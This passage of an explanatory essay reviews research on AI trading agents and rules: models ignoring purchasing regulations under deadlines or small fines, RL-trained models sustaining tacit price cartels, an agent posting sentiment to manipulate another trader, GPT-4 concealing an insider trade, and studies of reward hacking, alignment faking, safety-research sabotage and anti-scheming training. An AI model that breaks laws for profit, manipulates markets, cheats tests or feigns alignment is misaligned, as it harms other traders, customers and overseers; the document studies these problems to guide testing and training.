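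With that information, Gemini 3 Flash's compliance fell from 100% to 34%, and Gemma 4's from 100% to 48%. Five other models still complied every time. Okamoto and colleagues compare the effect to the result of a study of daycare centres, where parents came late more often after the centres introduced a fine, apparently because they saw the fine as a price. Gemini 3 Flash returned to full compliance when the fine was $7,200 and an audit was likely.

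The same study reports overall compliance rates of 43.5% to 89.5%, but these probably make rule-breaking look more common than it was. The average includes instructions that said certification was not mandatory. Another version of the instructions, as quoted in the study, says only that the state has a regulation covering purchases over $1,000, not what it requires. Choosing an uncertified supplier under either version may show a preference for saving money, but it is not clear disobedience.

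Urgency had an even stronger effect. With the vaguer wording and the small fine, an employee citing a deadline reduced every model's compliance to 9% or less. Adding an order to follow all applicable laws regardless of the user's request restored Qwen 3.5 Flash's compliance to 100%, but the other 11 models complied at most 45% of the time. Trading agents almost always work under time pressure, so firms should include urgency in their tests.

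The models mentioned the regulation in their reasoning for 96% of the 6,743 noncompliant choices, so a monitor could have flagged most of these violations from the explanation, unlike the insider trade that GPT-4 concealed. Mistral Small and Qwen 3.5 Flash were among the four most compliant models, but when they did violate the regulation, they were the most likely not to mention it.

Even fines that a model has to pay do not always prevent violations. *Business Arena* (Pan, Lian and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models $80,000 each to run a simulated import and export shop. The shop needs official approvals to sell in some markets, and the simulator fines it for trading without them. Each model ran the shop ten times.

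Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 paid no fines, and GPT-5.6 Sol averaged less than $100 per run. Gemini 3.1 Pro earned the most, finishing with an average of $188,488, but paid $2,900 in fines. MiniMax M2.5 averaged 22.7 violations and $51,750 in fines, and finished with $20,856.

Pan and colleagues note that stronger models generally comply better. This is partly a result of the scoring, because fines reduce a shop's final wealth. Fines account for almost 90% of MiniMax M2.5's loss. The averages for MiniMax M2.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro both imply a fine of about $2,280 per violation, so trading without approval was probably more often a mistake than a profitable choice.

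*Business Arena* tests whether a model is careful enough to find and follow a rule that serves its own interest, while EconSafeBench tests whether it will follow a rule that gets in the way of its target. A model could do well on the first test and badly on the second. Spoofing resembles the situation in EconSafeBench, because the profit is immediate and regulators catch only some spoofers.

### What training on profit teaches

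The models in these tests had not been trained on profit in the markets where they acted. In *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, Tran and Yu (2026) studied the effects of such training. They used reinforcement learning to train small language models (0.6 to 4 billion parameters) to set prices or trade against a rival.

A cartel is a group of competitors that keep prices high to share the profits a monopolist would earn. It lasts only if members who undercut the others end up worse off. To test for this, Tran and Yu copied a running market, forced one seller in the copy to cut its price for one round, and compared the rival's behaviour in the copy and the original. For example, if both sellers charge 1.81 and one drops to 1.63, a rival that matches the cut will charge 1.63 in the next round.

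A model's pricing strategy depended on its training partner. A model trained against a copy of itself learned to add a fixed markup to its costs and charged close to the competitive price. One trained against a rival that always copied its last price learned to keep prices high, because the rival would match any cut. One trained against a rival that often undercut it learned to match the cuts.

Tran and Yu then paired each trained model with a copy of itself. The table shows the first training run for two kinds of model. Profit is relative to the competitive level, and the gain from a cut is in units of one round's competitive profit.

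| Rival in training | Profit with a copy of itself | Share of a 10% cut that the copy matches | Gain from making the cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the model's last price | 1.50 | 0% | +0.39 |
| Often undercuts the model | 1.49 | 100% | −0.18 |

Both pairs charged about the same high price and earned similar profits, so an observer who saw only prices and profits could not tell them apart. But only the second pair punished a price cut. This difference could matter to a regulator, because a high price that two programs maintain by punishing cuts calls for a different remedy from one they maintain without punishment.

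The cartel was also fragile. Only four of nine training runs produced a pair that enforced the high price, two of them narrowly, and price cuts of up to 5% were still profitable. Each model had learned to match a competitor's price, which is normally lawful, rather than to punish rivals as a goal. The cartel appeared when two copies competed. Competing firms that buy the same trained model could therefore end up in such a cartel without contacting each other.

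High profits can also be accidental. In a simulated trading market, two copies of one model earned 1.15 times the competitive profit, about what a cartel would earn. Each had learned to order a quantity equal to the asset value stated in its instructions, and neither reacted to the other.

### Strategies that a model rarely tries

No language model in the study discovered the best response to the rival that undercut it, which was to start a costly price war. Such a war would have stopped the undercutting and paid for itself. The explanation lies in the training method, group relative policy optimisation. It runs eight versions of a session and compares the return $G_i$ that follows an action in each one with the group's average:

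$$A_i = G_i - \frac{1}{8}\sum_{j=1}^{8} G_j$$

Training makes an action more likely if $A_i$ is positive and less likely if $A_i$ is negative. An action that appears in none of a group's eight sessions is not reinforced, however profitable it would have been. The models started a price war only 5 to 23 times in about 40,000 responses to a price cut. Even at the higher rate, fewer than one group in 200 would contain a price war at a given decision. Simpler learners that tried every price found the price war in 49 of 50 runs, but they needed 30 times as much experience.

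This might make a language model less likely than Byrd's earlier agent to discover spoofing by chance. But a language model has probably read about spoofing, and describing the tactic in its instructions could lead it to try spoofing. Tran and Yu found that most of their trained models copied the price-war price when the prompt displayed it, even without provocation. Those models were very small, and larger ones may explore differently.

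### A trading agent with a social media account

Byrd has also studied a profit-trained agent that can influence other traders with words. In *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents* (Byrd, 2025), a neural network chooses a number of shares to trade and a sentiment from −1 to 1. A separate language model, Llama 3.2, turns the sentiment into a post about the stock. The agent's reward is the percentage change in its portfolio, with no term for the posts.

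Another trader reads a sample of posts, classifies them as positive, neutral or negative, and buys or sells accordingly. The agent can therefore profit by making this trader buy or sell at a convenient time, as in a pump-and-dump. Byrd compared 180 simulated trials in which the agent could post with 180 in which it could not. Average profit was 50% higher when the agent could post, rising from about $533 to $803 a day, and was higher for seven of the nine stocks. Byrd concludes that the agent learned to manipulate the other trader.

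The 50% increase is weaker evidence for that conclusion than it appears. Profits varied so much that, if the trials were independent, the increase would be only about 1.4 times its standard error, so chance could explain it. Comparing the same stocks on the same days might be more precise, but Byrd does not report such a comparison. The supposed victim's average loss also rose by only about $2 a day, while the agent gained an extra $270. Most of that money must have come from somewhere else, either because the victim's trades moved prices or because of luck.

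Byrd does not show whether the posts became more positive when the agent wanted to sell. Either that comparison or a trial with randomized sentiment would give more direct evidence. If the agent earned just as much with random posts, it could not have profited by choosing what to say.

The design still has a serious weakness, because neither part has both knowledge of the rule and the facts needed to apply it. The trading network has no concept of a post. The language model could recognise a pump-and-dump, but its input contains only recent orders and an instruction about how to feel, not the agent's holdings. A firm could give the language model the agent's position and require it to disclose that position or refuse to post.

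### Teaching rules and the reasons for them

A model can be taught rules in training as well as given them in its instructions. In *Deliberative Alignment* (2024), Guan and colleagues at OpenAI trained models on the text of safety policies. They first generated answers with reasoning about the policies, then removed the policies from the prompts and trained the model to produce the same reasoning and answers. In a second stage, another model that could see the policies scored new answers, and training rewarded those that scored higher.

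In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen and colleagues applied this method to covert misconduct. They taught OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini principles against deceiving users and the reasons for them. The rate of covert actions, such as withholding important information, fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. The trained models also recognised more often that they were being tested, which probably explains part of the improvement.

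Learning the reasons for rules could be especially useful when a prohibition depends on context. A model that knows only the rule "do not cancel large orders" would leave stale quotes in place when acting as a market maker. If it also knows that the law protects other traders from false signals, it has some basis for distinguishing those quotes from orders meant to mislead. No published experiment appears to test whether this kind of training prevents spoofing.

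Rewarding compliance, like rewarding profit, strengthens only what the model already tries. When an agent can't meet a target lawfully, it should tell the owner so. If the model almost never does this, the reward will rarely take effect, and the developer has to supply examples.

Tran and Yu's price-war experiment shows how such examples might work. The researchers replaced one in ten of the model's responses with a price war and trained the model as if it had chosen the price war itself. The model learned to start price wars in every run, but in three of four runs it did so only in situations like those where the researchers had inserted them. If a developer demonstrates lawful behaviour in only a few markets, the model may likewise learn to behave lawfully only in similar ones. Examples should therefore cover many markets and kinds of pressure, and the final test should use some that the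 model has not seen.

Misconduct that a model learns on one task can also spread beyond it. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on real tasks where cheating earned full reward. The model learned to cheat, and it also began pretending to share its developers' aims, cooperating with malicious users and sabotaging safety research, none of which it had been trained to do.

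Ordinary safety training in conversations made the model behave well in conversations, but it still misbehaved as an agent. Stating in the training prompt that cheating was acceptable, which MacDiarmid and colleagues call inoculation prompting, was more effective. It reduced the other misconduct by 75% to 90%, even though the model still cheated on almost every task. This is probably because rewarding a model for breaking its instructions teaches it to be the sort of model that breaks them. If the instructions permit cheating, the model learns only a way to pass the test.

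A firm could do the equivalent with a trading agent by telling it during training that the market is a game in which bait is allowed. This might prevent a habit of breaking rules from spreading to other tasks, such as its reports to customers. But it would not teach the agent to trade honestly, and the agent might still use bait after the firm withdrew the permission, so the firm would have to test for that separately.

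Azarbal and colleagues try to reduce the cheating itself in *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification* (2025). They collected a model's answers under instructions that discourage misconduct, so it misbehaved less, then trained it as if it had given those answers under instructions that allow misconduct. The model became less likely to write code that only passed faulty tests, and less likely to lie to users. For a trading agent, the firm would collect trades under a strict ban on bait and train on them under a permissive prompt, so that the agent would learn to trade honestly even when nothing forbade bait.

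A developer's description of its training methods is a poor substitute for testing the finished model. Okamoto and colleagues found that neither these descriptions nor standard benchmark scores predicted which models would comply with the purchasing rule.

### Agents in customers' brokerage accounts

Language models already trade for members of the public. In May 2026, the American broker Robinhood began letting customers connect their own AI agents to a separate trading account (Robinhood, 2026). The agent can use only the money in that account, and the customer can disconnect it at any time. Robinhood states in its terms that it "does not control, supervise, monitor, recommend, or audit" these agents and that customers must check that the agents work as intended.

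Robinhood (2026) said that more than 150,000 customers had opened such accounts by 29 September, the day it announced agents built into its own app. *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026) reported that users could choose between OpenAI and Anthropic models.

Most of these accounts are probably too small to move the price of a widely traded share. Thinly traded shares are more vulnerable, especially if many customers give similar instructions to the same model. An agent that can also post online could promote a share its owner holds, as in Byrd's experiment, and the broker might never see the post.

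According to Robinhood's *Put institutional power to work*, customers review each trade before the agent places it unless they turn this setting off. That would help a customer catch an order of the wrong size, but a customer who approves a bid still does not know whether the agent plans to cancel it.
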